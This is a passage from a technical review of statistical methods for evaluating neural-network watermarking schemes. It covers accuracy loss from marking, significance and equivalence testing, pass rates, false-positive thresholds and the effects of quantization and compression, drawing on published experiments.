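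*ComMark*, published in 2026, compares seven schemes with an unmarked model on four datasets, averaging five runs for each figure. Average clean accuracy is lower with the watermark in all 28 comparisons, by 0.44 to 3.41 points. For *ComMark*'s own scheme, the drop is 0.58 to 1.67 points. The 28 comparisons share four unmarked averages, so they are not independent, but their consistency suggests that these schemes usually reduce clean accuracy.

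Results for the same scheme can differ widely between laboratories. EWE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point in experiments by Lukas and colleagues and by nearly six in experiments by Ngo and colleagues. MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine images from two classes, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.90 points in *ComMark*. But in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) got only 85.0% accuracy with MEA-Defender, nine points less than with their own scheme.

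Both papers used ResNet-18. The unmarked network in *ComMark* reached 89.8%, about four points less than the best marked networks of Zhu and colleagues, so a weak baseline may explain part of the gap. The rest comes from the marked networks, which scored 88.9% in one paper and 85.0% in the other. The accuracy lost by embedding a watermark is specific to the implementation, so evaluators can't safely apply one paper's figure to another.

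### Noise from the test set and from training

Some of the published differences are too small to mean anything. For a model with true accuracy p and a test set of n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy, which is its typical chance deviation from p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Lukas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 host models had an accuracy of 94.2%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.23 points. If we treat the marked and unmarked scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.33 points, and chance alone produces differences of up to about 0.65 points 95% of the time.

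A one-point loss on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably real. But by the same calculation, assuming the standard test sets, chance could produce 13 of the 22 differences in the 2018 comparison by Chen and colleagues, including all but one of those for the Wide ResNet.

A paired test is more sensitive because it compares the two models image by image. Suppose the digit classifier in the running example gets 9,800 of 10,000 test images right without the watermark and 9,760 with it. Both models get 140 images wrong, only the marked model gets another 100 wrong, and only the unmarked model gets another 60 wrong. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 160 images that exactly one model gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better. If the watermark made no difference to accuracy, each of these 160 images would be equally likely to favour either model, and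 a split at least as uneven as 100 to 60 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The loss of 0.4 points is therefore significant at the usual 5% level. Treating the two scores as independent would give a p-value of about 5.4%, which is not significant. Pairing helps because the 140 images that are hard for both models no longer add noise. Readers can run the paired test only if authors publish each model's answer to each test image, or at least the two counts of images on which only one model is right.

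The random seed also affects accuracy. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. The difference between two of these unmarked networks could easily be mistaken for a small loss of accuracy caused by embedding a watermark.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) attributes most of this variation to the finite test set. Seeds that scored above average on one set of test images did no better than average on another, and networks trained in the standard way had nearly the same accuracy on the underlying population of images. The errors of different training runs were also approximately independent on each image. If so, each image that only one of two unmarked networks classifies correctly can be treated as a fair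 coin toss, and McNemar's test already accounts for most of the seed variation.

Marking can make training much less stable, though. Over repeated CIFAR-10 runs by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 points with their own scheme but 2.38 points with margin-based watermarking, which moves the triggers away from the boundaries between classes. When accuracy varies that much, a single marked model is a poor basis for estimating a scheme's usual loss. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points for both marked and unmarked models, comparing five of each gives the average loss to within about 0.29 points with 95% confidence. With ten of each, the margin of error is about 0.19 points. Using more seeds does not remove the uncertainty due to the limited set of test images.

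### Showing that the loss is small

A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real loss in accuracy, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that a watermark is harmless, though papers often argue that it does. Suppose the evaluator of the digit classifier had used only 1,000 test images and the results had kept the same proportions, with ten images that only the marked model gets wrong and six that only the unmarked model gets wrong. The loss would still be 0.4 points, but the p-value would be about 45%.

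A stricter standard is an equivalence margin, the largest loss the evaluator would accept, chosen before the experiment. The watermark passes if the upper confidence limit for the loss is below that margin. Suppose the margin is one point. With 10,000 images, the one-sided 95% limit is about 0.61 points, so the digit classifier's watermark passes even though the loss is statistically significant. With 1,000 images, the limit is about 1.06 points, so it fails even though the loss is not significant. With a margin of half a point, it would fail in both experiments.

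The acceptable loss depends on the application. Losing one percentage point may not matter in a photo-sorting app, but it could be far too much in a medical classifier that already makes few errors. Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one that the watermark meets.

### When the marked model does better

Wen and colleagues make triggers from ordinary training images by placing two of them in opposite corners of a larger picture or blending them. While training the watermarked model, they switch off a random selection of its weights at each step. This is meant to spread the watermark across the network, so that a thief cannot remove it by deleting a few weights.

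On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the unmarked ResNet-18 reached 65.98% accuracy and the marked versions reached between 69.42% and 69.70%. With 10,000 test images, this gain of about 3.5 points is more than five standard errors, so test-set noise is not a plausible explanation. The triggers are also an unlikely cause, because they make up less than 1% of the training data and have deliberately wrong labels.

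Wen and colleagues suggest that switching off weights made the network generalise better. This is plausible, since a similar technique called dropout is a common way to improve accuracy. But then the 3.5 points measure the benefit of a training method that the baseline did not have. Wen and colleagues do not report an unmarked network trained with the same method, or state that the marked and unmarked networks had equal training. If an unmarked network trained this way reached 71%, the watermark would have lowered accuracy by more than one point.

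The missing experiment would involve training unmarked and marked networks, each with and without the random switching, and comparing the clean accuracy of the marked and unmarked networks that have it. Wen and colleagues compared marked networks with and without the switching, but to test resistance to removal.

Their other figures also call for some caution. They report a preserving rate of 100% for their corner-based triggers on CIFAR-10, although accuracy fell from 94.49% to about 94.2%. They also state that marking changes accuracy by at most 0.5 points, which the Tiny-ImageNet result contradicts. Three repeated runs with the corner-based triggers differ by only 0.04 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, much less than one would expect from independent seeds. If the runs shared a seed or a starting network, they don't show much about how accuracy normally varies between training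 runs.

Ngo and colleagues also found an unexpected gain with a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The unmarked version scored 77.06%, while all eight versions marked with the method of Adi and colleagues scored between 78.36% and 80.19%. All eight comparisons use the same baseline figure, so an unusually poor unmarked network could explain much of the gain. Training more unmarked networks would show whether it does.

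### Accuracy by class

Average accuracy can hide severe damage to a single class. Lukas and colleagues noticed that some schemes, including EWE and the stamped triggers of Zhang and colleagues, could make the host stop recognizing one class altogether. With 1,000 equally common classes, each accounts for only 0.1% of the test images, so this failure lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In a ten-class problem, it would cause an obvious drop of nearly ten points. Lukas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the drop in accuracy for individual classes.

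Zhu and colleagues showed how misleading average accuracy can be by building a deliberately crude watermark. They labelled unaltered images from one CIFAR-100 class as another class and trained the host on them very often. In the extreme case, the host put every image from the first class in the second, so it could no longer recognise one of its 100 classes. The watermark still looks excellent by the usual standards, because overall accuracy fell by only about one point and copies of the host trained on its answers inherited the mark almost perfectly.

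But accuracy on a single class is noisier than overall accuracy. The standard ImageNet test has 50 images per class, so at 75% accuracy the standard error for one class is about six points. If two models made unrelated errors, about ten of the 1,000 classes would appear to lose 20 points or more by chance. Real models share many errors, so the number is smaller in practice, but even the largest drop may be due to chance.

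The owner can avoid most of this problem by first checking the classes that the watermark uses. A stamp that makes the classifier label cars as airplanes is most likely to affect accuracy on cars and airplanes, and the owner knows this before testing. A large drop in any other class should recur with new seeds or new images before anyone attributes it to the watermark.

### Effects that ordinary test images miss

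A marked model can also behave differently on inputs that the standard test set does not include. The trigger in *ComMark* is the loss of fine detail caused by mild JPEG-style compression, and the host learns to assign any image with this property to a target class. Other kinds of compression can partly reproduce this loss. Without special training to prevent accidental triggering, the host assigned 26% of WebP-compressed CIFAR-100 images to the target class. Training on processed images reduced this to 8%, still above the roughly 1% expected for a class that makes up 1% of the data.

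A user who uploads WebP pictures would therefore get noticeably worse results than the embedding loss of 1.03 points implies. Ordinary JPEG files could be an even bigger problem, since the trigger closely resembles JPEG compression at quality 90. An evaluator should test clean accuracy on the file formats that customers use.

Other side effects appear only when someone tries to fool the model. Zhu and colleagues trained unmarked and marked ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked them in two ways. The first attack uses a single alteration of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, chosen to cause errors on as many images as possible. The second uses a separate alteration of at most 50 pixels for each image. The table gives averages in per cent, with standard deviations.

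| Network | Clean accuracy | Fooled by one fixed alteration | Fooled by separate alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.32 ± 0.54 | 2.44 ± 0.80 | 32.36 ± 1.76 |
| EWE | 95.92 ± 0.64 | 83.20 ± 4.55 | 84.76 ± 5.04 |
| Randomised smoothing | 97.24 ± 0.17 | 71.04 ± 11.24 | 72.48 ± 12.76 |
| Margin-based | 89.80 ± 1.07 | 12.28 ± 1.37 | 38.88 ± 0.66 |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92 ± 1.66 | 67.08 ± 11.63 | 80.08 ± 3.88 |
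| Zhu and colleagues | 98.00 ± 0.20 | 2.52 ± 0.36 | 21.20 ± 0.93 |

Randomised smoothing is a training method that makes a watermark survive small changes to the weights. It lowered clean accuracy by only about one point here, but a single fixed alteration fooled the marked network on 71% of images, compared with 2.4% for the unmarked one. Measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

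Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness to a shortcut the network learns. A network trained to associate a stamp with the airplane class also responds to patterns that only roughly resemble the stamp, so an attacker can find one that works without knowing the original. In a more specific test that supports this explanation, they tried to make networks misclassify images from the watermark's source class as its target class. They succeeded 81% of the time with EWE, 75% with randomised smoothing and 8% with the unmarked network.

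Keeping the model on a server does not fully prevent the attack. An attacker can train a copy on the server's answers, use the copy to find a harmful alteration, and then use that alteration against the original. This worked on 48% of images with MEA-Defender, compared with 16% when the alteration came from an unrelated unmarked network.

Margin-based watermarking was much less vulnerable, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to how it trains the host network to resist alterations of its triggers. When they trained the margin-based network and the unmarked network in the same way to resist alterations of ordinary images, the unmarked one was still harder to fool.

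They conclude that all watermarks based on deliberately wrong labels create shortcuts, and they base this partly on earlier theoretical work on networks that memorise mislabelled data. Their own experiments cover four schemes with elaborate training methods, but they do not test those methods without the triggers. The results therefore do not show how much of the vulnerability comes from the wrong labels themselves, or whether 50 random-label triggers in an otherwise ordinary network would have a similar effect.

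Their remedy is to use difficult images with correct labels. They take an image generator that turns random noise into a picture of a chosen class, and steer it towards pictures that people can still recognise but an ordinary classifier gets wrong. The host network then learns to classify these pictures correctly, so it can be watermarked without learning wrong labels. Clean accuracy on Imagenette fell by only 0.32 points, and the watermarked network was harder to fool with separate alterations than the unmarked one.

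When the key pictures have correct labels, as with the adversarial keys of Le Merrer and colleagues, chance agreement is harder to calculate because a good independent model may also recognise the pictures. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the suspect model's accuracy on a second set of difficult pictures, chosen because the watermarked model gets them wrong.

The improved resistance may also come from the training methods rather than the triggers. Zhu and colleagues train the host to give stable answers when parts of a picture are missing and when its weights change slightly. They apply these methods to all the training data, so an unmarked network trained the same way could be just as hard to fool.

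## Experiments on whether verification succeeds on marked models

A watermark that leaves accuracy intact is still useless if verification fails on the marked model. Papers often report a single "success rate" as evidence that verification works, but this can mean either watermark accuracy or the pass rate (the share of marked models that reach the decision threshold).

### Watermark accuracy and pass rate

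Poursiami and colleagues report both the average number of matches and the number of models that passed for copies that a simulated thief has modified. In each of two ten-class experiments, three models averaged 10.7 matches out of 50, but two models passed in the first experiment and only one in the second. A model needs at least 14 matches to pass at the 0.1% level. The three models in the first experiment had 32 matches in total, so if two had at least 14 each, the third had at most four. Their average was below even the 11 matches needed at the 1% level, although two of the three passed.

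When the average is close to 100%, individual models can differ less from it. Three models that average 47.7 matches out of 50 have 143 in total, so each has at least 43, and all three pass.

*ComMark* reports a "watermark success rate", which is watermark accuracy averaged over five runs. For the seven schemes it compares, the averages range from 94.8% to 100%, compared with 1% to 9.5% for unmarked models. An average of 94.8% could come from five models with similar accuracies, or from four at 100% and one at 74%. All five would pass a 50% threshold in both cases, but with a 90% threshold the pass rate would be 100% in the first case and 80% in the second.

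### How many marked models to test

If all n marked models in an experiment pass verification, the true pass rate could still be well below 100%. The lower 95% confidence limit is the pass rate p at which all n models would pass only 5% of the time, so pⁿ = 0.05 and p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Marked models tested, all passing | Lower 95% limit on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
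| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If one model in ten fails, the limit drops to 61%.

The formula assumes that the models are independent examples of what the scheme produces, so each needs its own embedding with a fresh key and a fresh random seed. Querying one model ten times repeats the same answers. Ten models with different seeds but the same key show only how well that key works, and the next owner will draw a different key. Ten models made by fine-tuning a single finished host share whatever made that host easy or hard to mark.

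Pooling results from different hosts gives a larger sample but can hide a weak combination of classifier and dataset. Poursiami and colleagues marked small neural networks and two hyperdimensional classifiers, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, on four datasets, with three seeds for each combination. All 36 models must have passed, because the averages were 47.7 matches or more. The pooled lower limit on the pass rate is 92%, but this applies to the average over that mix of classifiers and datasets. For OnlineHD on spoken letters, all three models passed, which gives a lower limit of only 37%.

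### Label matches and bit errors

To count label matches, the owner needs only the class that the service returns for each trigger. More triggers make it easier to recognise a damaged copy. Suppose a copy has a 40% chance of giving the right label for each trigger, independently of the others, and the owner tests at the 0.1% level with ten classes. With 10 triggers, the owner needs six matches and recognises the copy about 17% of the time. With 20 triggers, the owner needs eight matches and recognises it 58% of the time, and with 50, the owner needs 14 and recognises it 97% of the time.

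The owner chooses the key's length before embedding the watermark and cannot extend it after someone steals a copy of the model. Extra triggers also help less if the model responds to them similarly, as it may with the collages in *DeepTracer*.

When the watermark is a message made of bits, the usual measure is the bit error rate. Reading the bits from the weights requires the model file but no queries, and the length of the message takes the place of the number of triggers. Black-box schemes read each bit from the model's outputs. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, for example, gives each copy of the model a ten-bit signature and represents each bit with a noise pattern at a fixed position in the image. To check a bit, the owner submits images with its pattern and counts the bit as present if enough of them produce the expected output.

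*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* reports bit accuracy and identification accuracy separately, and both are 100% for its image classifiers. The two can differ greatly when some bits are wrong. If each bit is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-bit signature is fully correct 90% of the time, but a 256-bit message only 8% of the time. Requiring zero errors, as BlackMarks does, would then miss most copies with the longer message, while requiring only 90% of the bits to match would detect nearly all of them.

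Using several images per bit reduces errors in reading the signature. If a single image gives the right bit 80% of the time, a ten-bit signature is fully correct in about 11% of cases. With a majority vote over nine independent images for each bit, this rises to 82%.

### Tests on output probabilities

Some tests use the model's confidence instead of its final label. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) apply such a test to three backdoor watermarks. They check whether the suspect model's confidence in the target class is higher for images with the trigger than for ordinary images. The test requires a service that returns probabilities.

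Li and colleagues' own scheme requires the suspect model's file. The owner repaints some of the training images, 10% in the main experiments, in the style of an oil painting, keeps their correct labels and trains the marked model on the altered training set. The owner also trains an unmarked model on the original images. For each repainted image, the owner computes the direction in which each weight in either model would have to move to change that model's error on the image. A second classifier learns to tell the marked model's directions from the unmarked model's. To test a suspect model, the owner feeds its directions to this second classifier and compares the results with those for the unmarked model. They suggest that an official registry of commercial models could give investigators the access they need.

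The test produces Δμ, the difference between the average scores of the suspect and unmarked models, and a p-value from a paired t-test, which compares the two models' scores image by image. With ten images, an intact copy of the CIFAR-10 host had a Δμ of 0.97 and a p-value of 10⁻⁷, while an independent model had a Δμ of 0.00 and a p-value of 1.00. An intact copy with a stamped-trigger watermark had a smaller difference in confidence, 0.91, but also a smaller p-value, 10⁻¹².

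The p-value is a poor measure of a watermark's strength because it also depends on how much the scores vary and on the number of images. The t-statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√m),

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of images. If d̄ is 0.2 and s is 0.3, ten images give a p-value of about 0.03 and 90 images give about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The watermark is equally strong in both cases. Li and colleagues likewise found that their p-values fell as they used more images.

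Testing with a large number of images can produce a false positive on a model that was not copied. Suppose a white square raises an unmarked classifier's confidence in "airplane" by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A test on ten images would not detect this difference, but a test on 1,000 would give a p-value below 0.001. The difference is real, but it isn't evidence of copying. Requiring a minimum difference, such as 0.2, as well as a small p-value would prevent this error.

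The p-value also describes variation between images, whereas the false-positive rate depends on variation between models. Li and colleagues demonstrate this problem using dataset inference, an earlier method that looks for traces of the owner's private training data. They ran it in three cases where the suspect and supposed victim models had different architectures and no training images in common. It wrongly indicated theft each time, with p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴.

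### Two ways to put schemes on one scale

A watermark accuracy of 55% is impressive with ten possible labels but close to chance with two. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, therefore subtract the chance level. For watermark accuracy A and c possible values per label or bit, the rescaled value is

max((A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c), 0).

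The formula converts chance accuracy to 0 and leaves a perfect match at 1. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.50 with ten labels and 0.10 with two. The formula assumes that an unmarked model matches 1/c of the key labels, which is right on average for random labels but not for adversarial images with their true labels.

It also ignores the length of the key, so matching 55% of the bits becomes 0.10 whether the message has 20 bits or 1,000, although a 20-bit message is far more likely to match that well by chance.

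Lukas and colleagues rescale by the decision threshold instead. They map the threshold θ to 0.5 and a perfect match to 1, with a straight line in between and below:

S(A) = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × (1 − A)/(1 − θ)).

On unmarked CIFAR-10 models, θ is about 0.15 for Adi and colleagues' random labels and 0.487 for Zhang and colleagues' noise triggers, which share a target class. Rescaling with these values turns a watermark accuracy of 57.5% into 0.75 for the first scheme but only 0.59 for the second.

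| Watermark accuracy | Chance subtracted, ten labels | Threshold 0.15 mapped to 0.5 | Threshold 0.487 mapped to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 48.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 57.5% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second scale makes it easy to see whether a model passes, but its lower half is misleading because a score just under 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has almost half of the watermark. With a threshold of 0.15, a model that matches 10% of the labels by chance scores 0.47, and one that matches none scores 0.41. Papers that use either scale should therefore also give the raw accuracy, the key length and the threshold.

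### Pass rate against false-positive rate

A pass rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, so the following table gives both for the damaged copy described earlier, which outputs each of 50 random trigger labels with a probability of 40%.

| Matches needed (of 50) | False-positive rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.94% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 0.029% | 97% |
| 18 | 0.00008% | 76% |
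| 22 | 0.00000005% | 33% |

Plotting the pass rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen marked model scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means the scores separate marked from unmarked models perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than guessing.

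*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports this area for fingerprinting, a related technique that recognises a model by answers it already gives, without embedding anything. The test included stolen copies that had been pruned, fine-tuned or otherwise altered. On CIFAR-100, the area ranged from 0.676 for the weakest of five methods to 0.936 for LiteGuard. The area is convenient for research because it ranks the methods without depending on a choice of threshold.

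Areas under the ROC curve are much less useful for deciding whether to accuse someone. Suppose that with one test, 94% of marked models score above every unmarked model and the other 6% score below all of them. With a second test, 6% of unmarked models score above every marked model and the rest score below all of them. Both tests have an area of 0.94, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first detects 94% of marked models and the second detects none, because a threshold that only 0.1% of unmarked models exceed is higher than every marked model's score.

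An owner who might accuse an honest competitor should first decide what false-positive rate is tolerable, then ask how many copies the test would detect at that rate. The area under the curve also includes thresholds that would flag a tenth or a third of honest models, which no sensible owner would use. The pass rate of marked models at a fixed, low false-positive rate is therefore the best single figure for accusations, if it is reported with a confidence limit and the number of marked models. With random labels, the binomial calculation gives the false-positive rate. Otherwise, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 unmarked models and finding no false positives.

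### Results on unaltered models

In 2025, Ngo and colleagues marked 60 networks, one for each combination of training method, trigger type, labelling and architecture that they tried. Forty-eight reached a watermark accuracy of 100%. Eleven of the other 12 had keys with varied labels. Keys with a shared label are evidently easier to learn, but they make false positives harder to rule out.

The lowest result was 74.5%, for a ResNet-18 marked by ROWBACK with adversarial images and varied labels. With the other three trigger types and varied labels, the same method reached at least 98.5%. The next lowest result was 89.5%, for a vision transformer. All 60 networks would pass at a threshold of 50%, but these two would fail at 90%. There was only one network per combination, so it is unclear whether the trigger type or an unlucky training run was responsible.

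Poursiami and colleagues found a much clearer failure in 2026. Besides AdaptHD and OnlineHD, they marked a simpler hyperdimensional classifier that represents each class by the sum of its training examples. Verification of this classifier failed on all four datasets, with averages of 3.0 to 7.7 matches, close to chance. On MNIST, each trigger appeared nine times among more than 4,000 digits per class, so it barely affected the sum. Training for AdaptHD and OnlineHD repeatedly corrects errors, so it kept adjusting these models on the triggers until they had learned them.

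Adding more copies of the triggers helped the simple classifier pass verification on some datasets. On MNIST, it passed with little loss of accuracy once the triggers amounted to 15% of the ordinary training data. On the smartphone motion data, it needed 25%, which greatly reduced accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it failed verification at the 0.1% level even with 50%. Reports of pass rates for this classifier therefore need to include the trigger share and the accuracy lost by embedding the watermark.

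### Ordinary changes in deployment

Models often change between training and use, even when nobody is trying to remove a watermark. Developers round or quantize the weights (store them with fewer bits) to save memory, prune the least important ones, or fine-tune the model on new data. Yang, Dang and Chang measured how such changes affected the watermark in a small MNIST network. The table gives watermark accuracy minus the accuracy expected by chance. The network's ordinary accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%.

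| Location of the mark | After embedding | After rounding | After pruning 40% | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest digits of the weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Signs of the weights | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Correlation with the weights | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Averaged weights (Uchida and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Trigger set of 1,000 images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

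Rounding erases the lowest digits, so the first scheme was bound to fail. Other low scores do not necessarily mean failure. The same scheme's score of 0.24 after pruning means that 62% of about 3,000 bits were correct, which is far more than chance would produce but well below a 90% threshold. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues scored only 0.80 even before any change because about 26 of its 256 bits were wrong, but the correct bits are still overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

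Recent tests of quantization mostly find small effects. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) tested models that several parties train together, each receiving a copy with its own mark. Reducing the weights from 32 bits to 16 or 8 lowered the verification rate by 0.83% and ordinary accuracy by about 2.1%. The accuracy loss was nearly the same at 16 bits as at 8, which is odd because 16-bit weights are much more precise. Something in the conversion other than the lower precision may have caused the loss.

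In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *ComMark*, its watermark lasted until the weights were reduced to 2 bits, while most of the watermarks it was compared with failed at 3 or 4 bits. A failure at such low precision matters only if the classifier still works, so evaluators should also report clean accuracy at each precision.

A service may also process the images it receives. When *ComMark* compressed its CIFAR-10 triggers in the WebP format, watermark accuracy fell to 55.8% for a host without special training. Training on processed images raised it to 88.6%. An owner whose key depends on fine details should therefore test it with the resizing and compression that online services commonly use.

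Poursiami and colleagues ran marked AdaptHD models on a programmable chip at reduced voltage and increased clock speed. Verification succeeded in every run even when the resulting hardware faults cut ordinary accuracy by as much as 22 points. It failed only when the classifier had become useless or the chip had stopped responding.

Deployment changes can also affect false positives. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark in text written by language models, so its rates are for texts, not models. The detection rate was 92.6% for one model and 90.9% for another after quantization to 8 bits, and 89.5% and 86.4% after quantization to 4 bits. When the models always chose the most probable next word, detection was slightly lower, at 88.4% and 83.5%. But the test then also flagged up to 5.5% and 4.8% of unwatermarked texts, so the original threshold no longer controlled false positives. Evaluators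 of classifiers should likewise apply each deployment change to both marked and unmarked models.

These results don't show that a watermark survives deliberate removal. In experiments by Poursiami and colleagues, the unaltered neural networks, AdaptHD models and OnlineHD models all passed verification, but every new model that a simulated thief trained on their outputs for ordinary inputs failed. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes against a wide range of attacks, and every scheme failed against at least one. They counted a removal as successful only if it lowered the model's accuracy by at most five points.

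## Experiments on models without the watermark

The binomial calculation gives the false-positive rate for a key with random labels. For stamps, collages and adversarial images, the rate depends on how other people's classifiers label them, so evaluators have to run verification on classifiers that don't carry the watermark.

In the basic design, the evaluator trains or collects several unmarked models, draws many keys the way an owner would, and tests every key on every model. The share of model-key pairs that reach the decision threshold estimates the false-positive rate. Separate counts for each model and each key show whether a few models or keys cause most of the false positives. An evaluator who uses unmarked models to choose the threshold needs other unmarked models to test it, because a threshold set just above the highest score in one group rules out false positives in that group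 but not in others.

Experiments tend to have many keys and few unmarked models, because each new model must be trained, while trying another key takes only some extra queries. Lukas and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 network and about 100 hours for ImageNet. At that speed, training 300 networks would take less than two weeks for CIFAR-10 but more than three years for ImageNet.

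### Measured thresholds for eleven schemes

Lukas and colleagues had to set their own decision thresholds because the papers on the eleven schemes they tested gave no method for doing so. For each scheme, they generated 100 keys of length 100 and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks (3,000 and 2,000 key-network pairs). They modelled the number of matches with a normal distribution and set the threshold at the 5% level, so that an unmarked model should reach it one time in 20.

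These thresholds can be compared with calculated ones. If an unmarked model matches each of the 100 labels or bits independently with probability p, the same normal approximation gives a threshold of

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

This is 0.149 for random labels with ten classes, 0.006 with 1,000 classes, and 0.582 for random bits. The table leaves out DeepMarks, which measures a correlation instead of a share of matches.

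| Scheme | Content of the key | CIFAR-10, calculated | CIFAR-10, measured | ImageNet, calculated | ImageNet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Abstract images, random labels | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| DAWN | Ordinary images, random labels | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unrelated images | Handwritten characters, shared label | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
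| Zhang and colleagues, noise | Noisy images, shared label | 0.149 | 0.487 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Zhang and colleagues, stamp | Stamped images, shared label | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| EWE | Stamped images, label of a similar class | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.006 | 0.164 |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | Adversarial images, true labels | – | 0.533 | – | 0.716 |
| BlackMarks | Adversarial images, bits | 0.582 | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.807 |
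| Uchida and colleagues | Bits in the weights | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| DeepSigns | Bits in inner activity | 0.582 | 0.525 | 0.582 | 0.585 |

Calculated and measured values agree closely for the random labels of Adi and colleagues and for the bits of Uchida and colleagues. But the number of matches must be whole, so the actual false-positive rate differs from the intended 5%. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.150 requires 16 matches out of 100, which an independent model reaches 4.0% of the time. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.007 requires only one match, and the chance of at least one is 9.5%, nearly twice the intended rate. Requiring two matches would reduce it to 0.46%. The normal approximation is inaccurate here because the expected number of matches is only 0.1.

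### How differences between models enter the threshold

It is unclear how Lukas and colleagues combined the results for different keys and models. In the text, they describe the watermark accuracy of every key and model pair, but in the caption to their results they describe a mean over the unmarked models. They also don't specify which standard deviation they used for the normal distribution.

This choice can change the threshold considerably. Suppose that all keys have the same target class, and that three of the 30 unmarked networks put every trigger in that class while the other 27 put none there. The average watermark accuracy is 10%. If the evaluator first averages over the models, every key scores 10% and there is no spread, so the threshold is 10%. Using the binomial spread around the average gives 14.9%, and using the standard deviation of the individual results, about 30 points,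 gives about 59%. The three networks, a tenth of the total, exceed all three thresholds because a normal distribution poorly describes scores that are all either 0% or 100%. Counting the pairs above each threshold would reveal the problem.

For the noise triggers, the measured threshold of 0.487 fits two distributions of watermark accuracy equally well, and an owner would want to know which is right. The average could be about 41% with a binomial spread, in which case nearly every unmarked network matches a large part of the key. It could also be 10% with a standard deviation of 24 points, in which case most unmarked networks match little of the key and a few match most of it.

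### Why some thresholds are far from chance

The threshold for noise is probably high because the images share a label. Lukas and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 on pixel values between 0 and 1. This hides most of the original image, so an unmarked network is likely to put many of the images in the same class. With 1,000 classes, that class is less often the target, but the threshold is still more than three times the calculated one.

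In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the key consisted of cat images with a white square stamped in the corner, labelled as dogs. The stamp leaves most of the image visible, so unmarked networks presumably still recognised most of the cats. This would explain why the threshold is lower than the one for random labels.

EWE's stamps show how the choice of classes can raise the threshold. EWE picks two classes that the host represents similarly. On ImageNet, these were the tiger shark and the hammerhead, and the stamp covered only 5 × 5 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. A network that sometimes confuses the two sharks will match part of the key without having learned any watermark. The threshold on ImageNet is 0.164, about 26 times the calculated one, compared with 0.052 on CIFAR-10, where the key labels deer as frogs.

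The key images of Le Merrer and colleagues carry their true labels, so an unmarked network matches the key wherever the alterations, which target one particular host, fail to mislead it. BlackMarks instead alters images to move the host's prediction from one group of classes to the other, and the same alteration may also move another network's prediction. BlackMarks includes a step to prevent this, but its ImageNet threshold is still 0.807. An owner who assumed that an unmarked network's bits were random and set the threshold at 0.582 could accuse many honest developers.

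Lukas and colleagues also found that the threshold varied with the scheme's settings for noise, stamps, BlackMarks and the scheme of Le Merrer and colleagues. The table gives the highest threshold for each scheme. Using it reduces the risk of false positives but makes copies harder to detect for owners who use other settings.

The thresholds for unrelated images are puzzling because they are almost the same as for random labels, even though the key has a single target class. Perhaps the unmarked networks spread the handwritten characters evenly over the classes, or perhaps the threshold experiment used varied labels. Lukas and colleagues don't discuss this. When *DeepTracer* tested the same type of scheme, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model had a watermark accuracy of 18.6%, which is above the 14.9% threshold from Lukas and colleagues. *DeepTracer* used a different network and different images, so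 a published threshold may not work for an owner's own key.

### Many keys, few models

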